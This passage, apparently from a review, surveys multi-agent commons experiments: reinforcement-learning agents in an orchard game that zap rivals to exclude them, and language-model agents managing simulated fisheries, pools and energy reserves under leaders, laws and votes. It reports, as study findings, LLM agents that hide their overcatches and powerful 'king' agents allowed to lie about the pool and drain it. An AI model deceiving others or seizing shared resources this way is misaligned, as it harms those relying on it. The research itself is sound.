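Recovery began after about 1,500 episodes. The agents learned that when apples were scarce, hitting a rival left more for the shooter, and they gradually began to fire when apples were more plentiful too. Peace declined, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

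The orchard recovered because agents in time-out cannot eat. Each hit removes one agent for 25 steps, so keeping six of the twelve in time-out at any moment takes about 240 hits per episode, or 20 per agent. Perolat and colleagues conclude that the agents solved the tragedy of the commons by reducing the number of active harvesters to what the orchard could support. When they trained agents without the beam, sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended.

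Firing the beam creates a social dilemma of its own. Perolat and colleagues mixed agents that fired it with agents that did not, and compared their harvests. Late in training, an agent collected more by firing no matter how many others fired, so the Nash equilibrium was for all twelve agents to fire. But the average harvest was highest when only five fired.

### Territories and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It drove the others out of a small territory and kept a healthy stock of apples there. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining orchard, and the armed agent collected more than they did. Within its territory, it behaved like the agent that had an orchard to itself, because the apples it left hanging were still there when it came back.

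Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam and varied the walls. Some maps had four walled regions with a single entrance each, another had extra entrances, and another had no interior walls. Inequality was greater where a single entrance made a region easy to defend. The first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the harvest for a long time.

When all regions were equally productive, the other agents eventually caught up with the early leader. When apples in one region grew closer together, and therefore regrew faster, the early leader kept its advantage. When regions had extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no lasting benefit. Exclusion can therefore preserve a resource without protecting most of its users, as happened under the proportional allocation rule that left a single player to maintain the pool.

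### Agents that care about one another

Later researchers changed what the agents want. Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave them inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. An agent i with a recent score e_i, in a group of N, then learns from

own points − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents j. The weight α measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β how much it dislikes being ahead. The recent score is a running total in which older points gradually lose weight. In Hughes's orchard experiments, agents that disliked being behind had a reason to punish those that took more.

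That motive can also start a cycle of retaliation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, retested the method with seven agents in a version where a shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. Suppose α is 0.5 and one rival is 12 points ahead, with everyone else level. The agent then loses 0.5 × 12/6 = 1 point in every step. It can erase the rival's lead with a single hit, losing 1 point only once. The rival is then far behind and has the same reason to fire back.

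Mohamed and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents can care about others without being told the others' rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards from what it sees and does, then uses this model to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. The researchers combined these estimates with several kinds of social preference. Benevolent agents value the average outcome of the others, while agents with a "social value orientation" weigh their own outcome against the others' in a fixed ratio. The table gives average results over eight training runs for each type of agent.

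| Type of agent | Total points | Points of the worst-off agent | Average step at which agents eat apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 211 | 28 | 46 |
| Selfish, with rescaled rewards | 302 | 31 | 108 |
| Benevolent, estimating others' rewards | 416 | 9 | 195 |
| Benevolent, seeing others' rewards | 657 | 1 | 195 |
| Social value orientation, seeing others' rewards | 744 | 3 | 349 |
| Inequity-averse, estimating others' rewards | 271 | 0 | 77 |
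| Inequity-averse, seeing others' rewards | −1,935 | −771 | 88 |

Benevolence doubled the total even when agents had to estimate the others' rewards. But part of that gain may not come from concern for others, since rescaling selfish agents' own rewards also raised the total, to 302. The worst-off agent earned more points with rescaled rewards than in any other condition.

The benevolent agents that saw the others' rewards had a high total of 657 points, but one agent collected about 560 of them. The other six averaged about 16 each, well below the 30 that selfish agents averaged. The orchard lasted longer, but one agent was again doing most of the harvesting.

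The total of −1,935 is an average over very different runs. Its 95% confidence interval is ±4,576, which is what one run at about −15,500 and seven near zero would produce. The agents would have eaten almost nothing in the seven runs and landed about 300 hits per episode in the other. Benevolence was not completely safe either. When Mohamed and colleagues added estimated benevolence directly to the reward, instead of using it to weight the learning updates as in the table, the average was −1,604. The reported spread fits seven runs at about 390 points and one in which the agents kept hitting each other with beams.

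Larger groups fought more. With nine agents instead of seven, the total for benevolent agents that estimated others' rewards fell from 416 to −3,770, and the total for inequity-averse agents that saw others' rewards fell to −12,818. Only one type of agent with a social preference avoided negative totals, and that type had harvested no more than selfish agents in groups of seven.

Altruism can also be exploited. In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues found that adding altruistic agents could raise the total harvest, but that these agents in effect supported their selfish peers, according to *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026).

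### Sanctions and gossip

In the original orchard, agents fire at rivals whether or not those rivals have taken too much, so being hit does not teach an agent to hold back. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues (2023) built agents that can learn from punishment. According to Mohamed and colleagues, these agents learn which behaviour their group disapproves of by watching public sanctions.

Wu instead gives ten DQN agents a fixed set of rules for judging one another. An agent rates others as bad if it sees them eat one of the last two apples in view, and as good if they stand next to such an apple and leave it. If it sees no apples, it rates everyone nearby as bad. It also rates others as bad for firing at an agent with a good reputation, but not for firing at one with a bad reputation.

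Opinions range from −1 to 1. Agents either keep their opinions private, average them with the opinions of agents within five cells, or average them with everyone's. An agent's reputation is the group's average opinion of it over recent observations, and the agent receives this value as extra reward at every step.

Without reputation, the average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training and then fell to about 50. With reputation, it rose above 110, regardless of how far gossip reached. The average step at which agents ate their apples fell from about 480 to 260 without reputation, but stayed well above 260 with it. Reputation also left fewer agents in time-out, so the larger harvest did not come from excluding more of them.

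These agents show restraint, but the system rewards them for it directly. A perfect reputation earns an agent as much reward in each step as one apple. Over a 1,000-step episode, an average reputation of 0.11 would earn as much as the whole harvest of 110 apples.

Gossip had a smaller effect than reputation. Even when agents kept their opinions private, each agent's reward still depended on the group's average opinion of it. Wider gossip led agents to eat later in the episode and made results vary less between runs. When all agents shared opinions with each other, the harvest was largest but less equally divided. Wu suggests that agents with bad reputations then became targets for the whole group and had little chance to recover. Local gossip kept most of the benefit without this loss of equality.

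Wu also assumes that all gossip is truthful. Since agents may fire freely at those with a bad reputation, a dishonest agent could spread false opinions to get a competitor removed.

### Taking turns

Agents can also reduce the number of active harvesters without using a beam. Danassis and colleagues simulated a fishery with no map and no way to exclude anyone. Each agent sees only its own last effort and catch, plus a number that cycles through a fixed sequence. The number has no built-in meaning, but the agents can use it like a calendar.

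In one run with four agents and four numbers, two agents learned to fish on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished constantly at about 40% of full effort. In groups of eight with the signal, 61% of agents were nearly idle at any given moment and 30% were fishing hard. In a run with two agents and three numbers, each agent fished on a different number and both rested on the third, which gave the stock time to regrow.

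The signal raised the total catch by an average of 258% across all group sizes and resource levels. This average is higher than the gain in a typical fishery because in some comparisons the agents without the signal destroyed the stock early and caught very little. The gain was below 10% where fish were abundant.

The signal mattered most in large groups. With it, groups of 32 learned to preserve stocks of 0.6 times the critical size (above which even full effort is safe), and groups of 64 learned to preserve stocks of 0.9 times that size. Without it, neither succeeded at any level below the critical size. Longer cycles also helped. For groups of 32, a cycle of 16 numbers raised the catch by 263% and one of 48 raised it by 474%, perhaps because longer cycles allow more rest periods.

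Danassis and colleagues also tried a different learning algorithm, DDPG, and found no sustainable strategies with or without the signal.

### How much depends on the set-up

The recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw also depends on the learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced all three phases with DQN. When they trained selfish agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a newer, widely used method, the agents depleted the orchard and never recovered, even with longer training and different settings.

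| Experiment | Number of agents | Algorithm | Outcome for selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | DQN | Depletion, then recovery through exclusion |
| Caftory and colleagues | 5 | DQN | Depletion, then recovery |
| Caftory and colleagues | 5 | PPO | Lasting depletion |
| Wu | 10 | DQN | Harvest stays about a quarter below its early peak |
| Mohamed and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Very early harvesting, at step 46 on average |

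Caftory and colleagues suggest that PPO gets stuck because it learns only from recent episodes. Once every agent overharvests, those episodes no longer show what a healthy orchard can yield. DQN also learns from stored older experience. This difference cannot be the whole explanation, since Wu's selfish agents also used DQN and did not recover. Those agents had a different map and saw only five cells around them.

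The length of training also matters. If the original experiment had stopped after 1,400 episodes, its results would have suggested that learning agents ruin the orchard. But more training does not always help. Wu's runs lasted more than 5,000 episodes. Mohamed and colleagues doubled the training of agents that had memory and saw only part of the map, from 7 to 14 million steps. Most of those that estimated others' rewards barely changed after the first half, and one inequity-averse version went back to fighting with beams. Benevolent agents that saw the others' actual rewards kept improving.

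*SocialJax* (2025) traces the orchard from the human token game through the 2017 version to Commons Harvest, a group of environments in the Melting Pot test suite. A standard version has seven agents, four large patches and two small ones, according to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025). In other versions, agents can defend rooms full of apples, though in one of them only by working in pairs.

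When few apples remain, they regrow much more slowly in Melting Pot than in the original. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the chance per step as 0.5% with two apples nearby and 0.1% with one, compared with 1% for both in the original. In the five-cell cross, an agent that always leaves one apple would get about 4 new apples in 1,000 steps instead of 40. A patch with one apple can still regrow, but it yields so little within an episode that agents have to start holding back much earlier.

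The newest version, *OpenSocialJax* (2026), has five agents, and a hit sends the target back to a starting point for 12 steps instead of removing it for 25. Each of these changes affects how quickly the orchard collapses or how well the beam can protect it, so a score from one version is a poor guide to performance in another.

### Restraint or fewer harvesters?

The sustainability measure records when agents eat, so it rises whether they hold back or sit in time-out. The peace measure helps separate the two. In the original experiment, sustainability recovered as peace fell, which suggests that agents were being excluded rather than holding back, while Wu's reputation system raised both measures. A more direct test would be to train agents with the beam, then switch it off and see whether they still leave apples uneaten. Perolat and colleagues did study agents without the beam, but those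 agents had never had one, so that experiment shows only that selfish agents did not learn enough restraint on their own.

Caftory and colleagues produced restraint by replacing the reward for eating apples. They trained a separate network on comparisons between whole episodes, labelled only with which group had done better overall, and used its output to reward each agent's individual actions. One version of the network learned to give less reward for eating an apple with no others around it than for eating one with four neighbours. PPO agents trained on the new rewards escaped lasting depletion, but they were no longer selfish users, because their rewards were derived from judgements of how well the group did.

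Restraint can also evolve without such a judge. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates thousands of agents in a large orchard that never resets. The agents have no beam and earn no points. They need food to survive and reproduce, and their offspring inherit their neural networks with small mutations. A few apples also appear at random, so a stripped patch can regrow.

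Some evolved agents travelled widely and ate whatever they found, while others stayed beside a patch and waited for it to spread. When the researchers tested 50 agents individually, 9 ate less readily where apples were abundant than where they were scarce, the reverse of what the reward network of Caftory and colleagues encouraged. This behaviour can still make sense for an agent that can move on, because waiting is worthwhile only in a rich patch. When offspring appeared nearby, the agents ate more at first, then slowed down and spread out.

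The number of harvesters also adjusted to the food supply, since agents starved when food ran short and multiplied when it returned. Hamon and colleagues say that this and the random regrowth may both have helped prevent depletion, so restraint was probably only part of the reason the orchard survived. But in three of the five runs, food and population grew so fast that the system collapsed after several generations.

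## Language models running a fishery

Unlike the agents in the orchard, large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have already learned from vast amounts of text, and they can discuss a shared resource in ordinary sentences. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether such models can sustain a shared resource, using a simulation they built called GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation). Researchers have since changed its rules in many ways.

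### The rules of GovSim

Five agents, each run by its own copy of the same language model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month they decide privately how much to catch. The agents then learn how much each of them caught and discuss whatever they like. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. The fishery collapses for good if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. In two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, the agents are shepherds who put sheep on a pasture or factory owners who pollute a river.

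If the group catches H tons from a full lake, 100 − H tons remain and double to 2(100 − H). The lake refills if H is at most 50, so each of the five agents can take 10 tons in the first month. In later months, the group can sustainably catch half the current stock. Even a small excess can empty the lake within months. If each agent takes 12 tons every month, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and the third catch empties the lake.

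An agent can gain by cheating a little if the others tolerate it. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake then recovers to only 80 tons, and all five agents have to cut their catch to 6 tons each for a month to refill it. Over the two months, the cheater catches 26 tons instead of 20, and each of the others catches 16.

GovSim limits how much an agent can gain by asking for all the fish. When requests exceed the stock, it hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents that still want more. If one agent asks for everything while the others each ask for their sustainable share of 10 tons, the first agent gets about 60 tons, the same as six months of sustainable fishing. A selfish agent that knows when the game ends would therefore wait until fewer than six months remain before asking for everything.

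### The results of 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with five runs per scenario. The table combines the three scenarios. An agent that takes the sustainable share every month ends up with 120 units.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average survival in months | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
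| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

A catch of 20 units per agent means the group used up the resource at the first opportunity. Even GPT-4o, the best model at the time, depleted it in 7 of 15 runs. The models did better with fish than with sheep or pollution, perhaps because a fishing agent has to track only one quantity.

Piatti and colleagues then stopped the four most successful models from holding discussions, and overuse rose by 22%. More than half of what agents had said in discussions was negotiation, and most conversations ended with a limit at or below the sustainable catch. Nothing enforced these limits or the agreements that people made by text message in the token game. An agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided mentioning it.

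But discussion comes after the harvest in GovSim, so it cannot help a group that empties the lake in the first month. A later version in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) opens with a round in which agents can only talk. It also warns them when the stock falls below 40% of capacity and again below 20%.

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer had instructions to maximise its own profit without regard for the others, and no information about their agreements. The share of runs that survived dropped from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 to 35 units. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. The four established agents could only use persuasion, since GovSim has no fines and no way to expel an agent.

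The last test was based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?", which philosophers call universalization. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. On average, groups with this hint survived four months longer and caught 29 more units per agent. But the sentence stated the current sustainable limit as a number, so agents no longer had to work it out.

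### What the reproductions changed

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery scenario with three runs per model and added some newer models. The table gives months survived and tons caught per agent.

| Model | Months without hint | Catch without hint | Months with hint | Catch with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |
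| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 71 | 12 | 116 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 | 12 | 120 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 29 | 12 | 89 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 23 | 12 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 27 | 6.7 | 51 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 33 | 1 | 20 |

As in the original results, large models succeeded and small ones failed, but many of the small ones succeeded with the hint. The survival rate is also a poor measure of how well a model manages the fishery. Without the hint, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both had perfect survival rates, but GPT-4o caught only three fifths of the fish it could have.

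Silverio and colleagues (2026), in another *Reproducibility Study*, later found that a model does not need to be large to sustain the resource. They succeeded with a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also found that models trained this way did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

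Both studies also examined why the hint works. Silverio and colleagues tried other moral and social reasoning and found that prompts with explicit numbers consistently did better than abstract ethical ones. They attribute most of the hint's effect to the number rather than the principle. Van Erven and colleagues found that older models benefited a lot from explicit limits, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied.

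Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one lake. Groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents always emptied the lake in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, every run lasted all 12 months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents among the five, one run in three lasted that long, and with three or four, none did. GPT-4o-mini agents cut their catches once the others had explained the problem, but if there were too many of them, the first harvest left too few fish for the stock to recover. The outcome depended on the initial share of cooperators, as in many of the imitation models, although here cooperators win others over by argument instead of by earning more. The partner model also mattered, since groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

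### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave each group a leader. The groups fish for up to six cycles, and each cycle begins with a proposal for managing the lake. In some groups, four candidates write competing proposals and the other agents vote. In others, the same agent leads throughout. The leader sees everyone's catch, reports on it and opens the discussion, but each agent still decides for itself how much to take.

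The instructions give each leader one of four characters, ranging from altruistic (the group's catch matters most) through prosocial and individualistic to competitive (getting ahead of the others matters most). The remaining fish multiply each cycle by a random factor between 1 and 3. The lake is somewhat less productive than one where the fish always double, because the limit of 100 tons reduces the gains from good cycles that would otherwise offset the bad ones. If the agents leave 50 tons, they can expect an average of 87.5 the next cycle instead of 100.

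| Leadership | 8 agents (GPT-4o): runs that lasted | 8 agents: total catch | 20 agents (GPT-4.1): runs that lasted | 20 agents: total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 118 | 0% | 100 |
| Elected | 63% | 179 | 90% | 161 |
| Always a prosocial leader | 90% | 221 | 100% | 173 |
| Always an altruistic leader | 80% | 182 | 70% | 137 |
| Always an individualistic leader | 40% | 165 | 10% | 111 |
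| Always a competitive leader | 0% | 101 | 10% | 105 |

Across all the simulations, groups with elected leaders survived 128.6% longer than groups without leaders and caught 55.4% more. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did even better in both columns of the table. Elections helped mainly by keeping bad leaders out, because voters strongly preferred prosocial and altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

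A prosocial leader in the group of eight took about 5 tons per cycle. Its own restraint could not have saved the lake if the other seven had fished as they did without a leader, so its proposals must have influenced them. But groups with leaders also received a plan before their first harvest, whereas leaderless groups could talk only after it. All the leaderless groups of 20 emptied the lake in the first cycle. Part of the benefit of having a leader may therefore come from an early message that anyone could have sent. Comparing these groups with leaderless groups that talk before they fish would separate the effect of the leader from the effect of the early message.

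### Bosses and kings

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied leaders with real power over the resource. Four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds, and whatever they leave doubles, up to $120. They cannot talk. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes. At the end of each round, every agent also earns a quarter of what is left in the pool. Taking $3 therefore earns an agent a net 25 cents in that round and costs each of the others 75 cents.

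In the basic game, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king alone knows the size of the pool and can lie about it to the others. The table shows the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models.

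| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all eleven models, the survival rate was 34.5% lower with a boss than when agents had equal power, 72.7% lower with a king, and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie. The pool collapsed sooner when the powerful agent took a larger share of what remained.

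The kings that destroyed the pool early acted against their own interests. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each and leave $75. If the king takes all of it, it earns $25 once and the pool is gone. If it takes only $15, it earns $20 and the pool refills, so it can earn the same in every later round, for a total of $240. Taking everything is better only in the last round. In the runs that survived to the end, GPT-4o's and o3's kings came close to this plan, taking little at first and a large share in the final round. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about 96% of the remaining pool straight away.

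GPT-4o-mini's results also show how much survival rates depend on the game. The model emptied GovSim's lake in the first month but preserved Borah's pool, without any discussion, in every run where agents had equal power. Borah's agents earn money from what they leave behind, so they give up less by holding back, and their instructions state the payoff formula.

### Norms without stated payoffs

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are not told how their actions affect their payoffs. Agents choose how hard to fish, see their own results and those of a few others, and can pay to punish another agent. In each round they also propose rules in ordinary language and vote on one. Each agent uses up a fixed amount of its wealth per round, and a simulation ends if the fish run out or any agent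 starves. The stock grows logistically, with a regeneration rate of 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one.

Agents also start with either an altruistic motto, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one. In the harsh environment, larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 survived longer with altruistic mottos, while smaller models collapsed early whatever their motto. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better with selfish mottos, because altruistic agents sometimes caught so little that one starved. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit there by raising its catch cautiously once the stock was stable, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 kept to conservative rules and lasted about 30 rounds.

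Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from one another survived 16 rounds on average. Learning from others raised this only to about 18, but voting raised it to 27. With selfish mottos, groups that voted without seeing others' results lasted 38 rounds. An agreed rule gives agents something to follow other than the month's highest earner, who may be overfishing. In the models where users copy high earners, this kind of imitation also destroyed the stock.

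### Laws that the agents write themselves

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents can propose binding laws after each harvest. Each law is a short computer program, which a checker runs on a copy of the simulation to show the voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group.

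Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, or 35 for the whole group. An agent that catches less uses its savings, and if those run out, it leaves the game permanently. Rehm compared three settings, using eight models with five runs each. A run succeeds if the group lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. Removing a member by law does not count as starvation.

| Setting | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable catch per round | Success without laws | Success with laws |
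|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | Falls to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, the lake can yield 15 units more than the group needs, so agents only have to stop overfishing, and a law that limits catches is enough. The gain of 22.5 percentage points is nine more successes in 40 runs. On its own, the gain is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but it is not after Rehm's correction for six comparisons (p = 0.211), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

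Under fatal scarcity, a catch limit cannot feed everyone, because a yield of 28 units supports exactly four agents, and sharing it equally among five leaves them all hungry. The group needs either a reserve from outside the lake or fewer members. Agents saw this and often proposed removing someone, but they rarely agreed to it. Across the three settings, 17% of all proposals were laws whose preview named the agents to be removed, and voters passed 1.6% of these. Catch limits made up 47% of proposals, and voters passed 35% of them.

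Many of the proposed removal laws would have removed more agents than necessary for a lake that could support four. Of the 118 removal laws proposed under fatal scarcity, 91 would have removed at least two agents at once, often including the agent proposing the law. Agents who would have been removed voted yes 6% of the time, compared with 18% for those who would have stayed. Only one of the 91 passed. It removed four agents, three of whom had voted for it, and the run in which it passed was the only successful one.

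Voters were much more willing to approve a law that removed an agent if the removal was delayed. Rehm took a law from one of the runs and put it to voters in different forms. They approved it on 8% of ballots when the preview named the agent who would be removed, and on 55% when the removal would come in a later round and the preview showed no one being removed. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

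Rehm also tried three changes under fatal scarcity:

| Change | Success rate | How the successful groups survived |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning before proposals and decisions | 27.5% | All of them removed members |
| A treasury of 100 units at the start | 27.5% | Ten of eleven shared out the treasury and kept all five members |
| One agent can pass laws without a vote | 15.0% | Removal laws always passed |

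Rehm identifies the vote as the main obstacle, but the agents had trouble with conservation too. Under duress, the agents don't have to remove anyone, because the early surplus, if saved, is just large enough to cover the later shortage. Only 5% of groups managed this, with or without laws. A treasury of 100 units could cover a shortfall of 7 units per round for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game, but 29 of the 40 groups that had one still failed. They overfished about as severely as groups without one.

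### Arithmetic, obedience, recall or restraint?

The survival rate doesn't show why a group of language models kept a lake's fish from dying out. The models may have calculated well, done what their instructions suggested, recalled a well-known problem from their training, or held back despite an incentive to take more.

There is good evidence that arithmetic matters. Piatti and colleagues gave each model short problems outside the game. Models that more often chose a sustainable harvest in these problems also survived longer in GovSim, and the test scores accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. The correlation alone doesn't prove that calculation is the cause, because better models tend to do better on most tasks. GPT-4o-mini's behaviour is stronger evidence. In every run by Curvo and colleagues, its five agents took exactly 20 tons each in the first month, which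 divided the 100 tons equally but left no fish. When the hint supplied the right number, they took 10 tons each and never overfished.

Models that do the arithmetic correctly can still overuse the resource. In Borah's tests, GPT-4o-mini identified a sustainable harvest every time, and all six models in the table chose the more profitable long-term strategy in at least 92% of questions. Yet most of the six destroyed the pool when one agent was king.

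Small changes in wording can have large effects, which suggests that agents partly do what the prompt implies. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's rules and arithmetic fixed and added sentences about how the agents regarded one another. In groups of three, agents told that they liked or trusted one another, or were open to one another's proposals, generally managed the lake better than agents told that they were hostile, with a clear difference in 10 of 12 comparisons. Adding friendly sentences to a prompt that didn't mention relationships helped some models and harmed others. GPT-4.1 hardly changed in groups of five, so sensitivity to the wording varies between models.

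In Rehm's experiments, agents under fatal scarcity approved their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. The hint about everyone taking too much may also work partly as an instruction. It raised GPT-4o's catch from 71 to 116 tons, but a warning against overfishing gives a cautious agent a reason to fish more only if the agent treats the number as a target. Even without a hint, the prompt can favour conservation. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which each agent is instructed to maximise its harvest over the long run, which already rules out emptying the lake in the first month.

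It is harder to test whether models are recalling a cooperative strategy from their training. Gupta and colleagues argue that models may do this, instead of working a strategy out, when a game's rewards are stated openly. Most of the groups they tested collapsed within 50 rounds once the payoffs were hidden, as would be expected if models relied on recall, but hidden payoffs would also make the game harder for a model that had never read about the commons. Results from the original GovSim count against simple recall of the most famous version, Hardin's story about a pasture, because models did worse with the pasture than with the lake.

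A familiar setting may still help. Curvo and colleagues kept the same arithmetic but had the agents clear trash from a shared house. Most models lasted all 12 months, including GPT-4o-mini and several others that had failed in the fishery. The agents often discussed taking turns, which they never did in the fishery. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from their training how people share household chores, though they also consider that agents may try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. If models rely on what they have learned about familiar situations, a good result with one resource is weak evidence of how they would manage another.

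Agents can sustain the fishery without language or recall. *Kant-Q* (2026) rebuilt GovSim's fishery for simple programs that learn by trial and error to increase only their own catch. Their only input is the amount of fish, and their discount factor is 0.9 per month. After training, they kept the fishery going for all 12 months and caught 113 tons each on average, more than GPT-4o did without the hint. They shared the catch unequally and took more than the sustainable amount in 16% of cases. When the programs had to learn one action that all five would take, each caught the full 120 tons. Although the programs had the advantage of practice, their results show that a high survival rate in GovSim does not prove concern for others.

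Only situations in which an agent would gain by taking more can provide evidence of real restraint. Borah's game with equal power is one such situation. Each agent earns $30 per round from the full pool if nobody takes anything, but only $20 if each takes $15, even though the pool still refills. Yet in any given round, an individual agent earns more by taking its $15. GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B took at least the full sustainable harvest over the whole game, so they protected the pool's future but gave up much of what they could have earned together. This fits farsighted self-interest, as do the large final-round catches of the GPT-4o and o3 kings. The Gemini-3.1-Flash king is a better candidate for restraint, because it took on average only 15% of what the others left, and its pool survived in every run.

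## An energy reserve with the regrowth rate varied

Most of the fisheries in the previous section had a single growth rule, so they cannot show how regrowth speed affects groups of language models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) varies the regrowth rate while keeping the agents' needs and instructions the same. Four copies of one model draw on a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. They cannot communicate or see what the others take, and they are not instructed to preserve the reserve.

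### How the reserve works

Each agent manages electricity for one user with their own power source and battery. By day it has 7.25 kWh to spare, which it can store in the battery or contribute to the reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, but it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that demand. The battery supplies what it can, and the agent can then request up to the remaining amount from the reserve. If total requests exceed the reserve, each agent gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid electricity covers the rest.

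An agent that stores its whole surplus and switches nothing off lacks 2.75 kWh a night, so the four agents together need 11 kWh from the reserve. (On the first night they need only 1 kWh, because the batteries start partly charged.) With S for the reserve at the start of a round and K for its capacity, the reserve at the end of the day is

S + rS(1 − S/K) + 0.95 × contributions,

or K if that is smaller. The night's withdrawals then reduce it. Real batteries do not regrow like this, but the logistic equation makes the reserve behave like a fish stock. The capacity starts at 60 kWh and wears down with use, faster if the reserve ends the night less than 30% full.

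The experiment compares demand with peak regrowth, the maximum sustainable yield of rK/4:

demand-to-yield ratio = demand/(rK/4) = 11/(15r) at full capacity.

The reserve starts at 30 kWh, the level at which it regrows fastest. Only the regeneration rate differs between the four main conditions:

| Demand-to-yield ratio | Regeneration rate | Peak regrowth (kWh per round) | Peak regrowth minus demand (kWh per round) |
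|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.917 | 13.75 | +2.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.733 | 11.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.667 | 10.00 | −1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.611 | 9.17 | −1.83 |

The same ratio also depends on the number of agents. At the highest regeneration rate, a fifth agent with the same needs would raise it from 0.8 to 1.0, and a sixth would raise it to 1.2.

The instructions tell each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run while limiting how much power it buys from the grid and how much demand it switches off. They also warn that heavy use of the reserve lowers its future capacity for everyone. Agents see the current reserve, its capacity and the expected regrowth, but not the ratio, the length of the run or a record of earlier rounds.

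### Depletion above a ratio of 1

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured how far the reserve was below half of capacity at the end of each night. Their "reserve gap" is the average shortfall over the 24 rounds, divided by half of capacity. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half of capacity and 1 if it ends every night empty. The table shows averages over ten runs for each model. In the last row, regrowth is fast but demand is higher.

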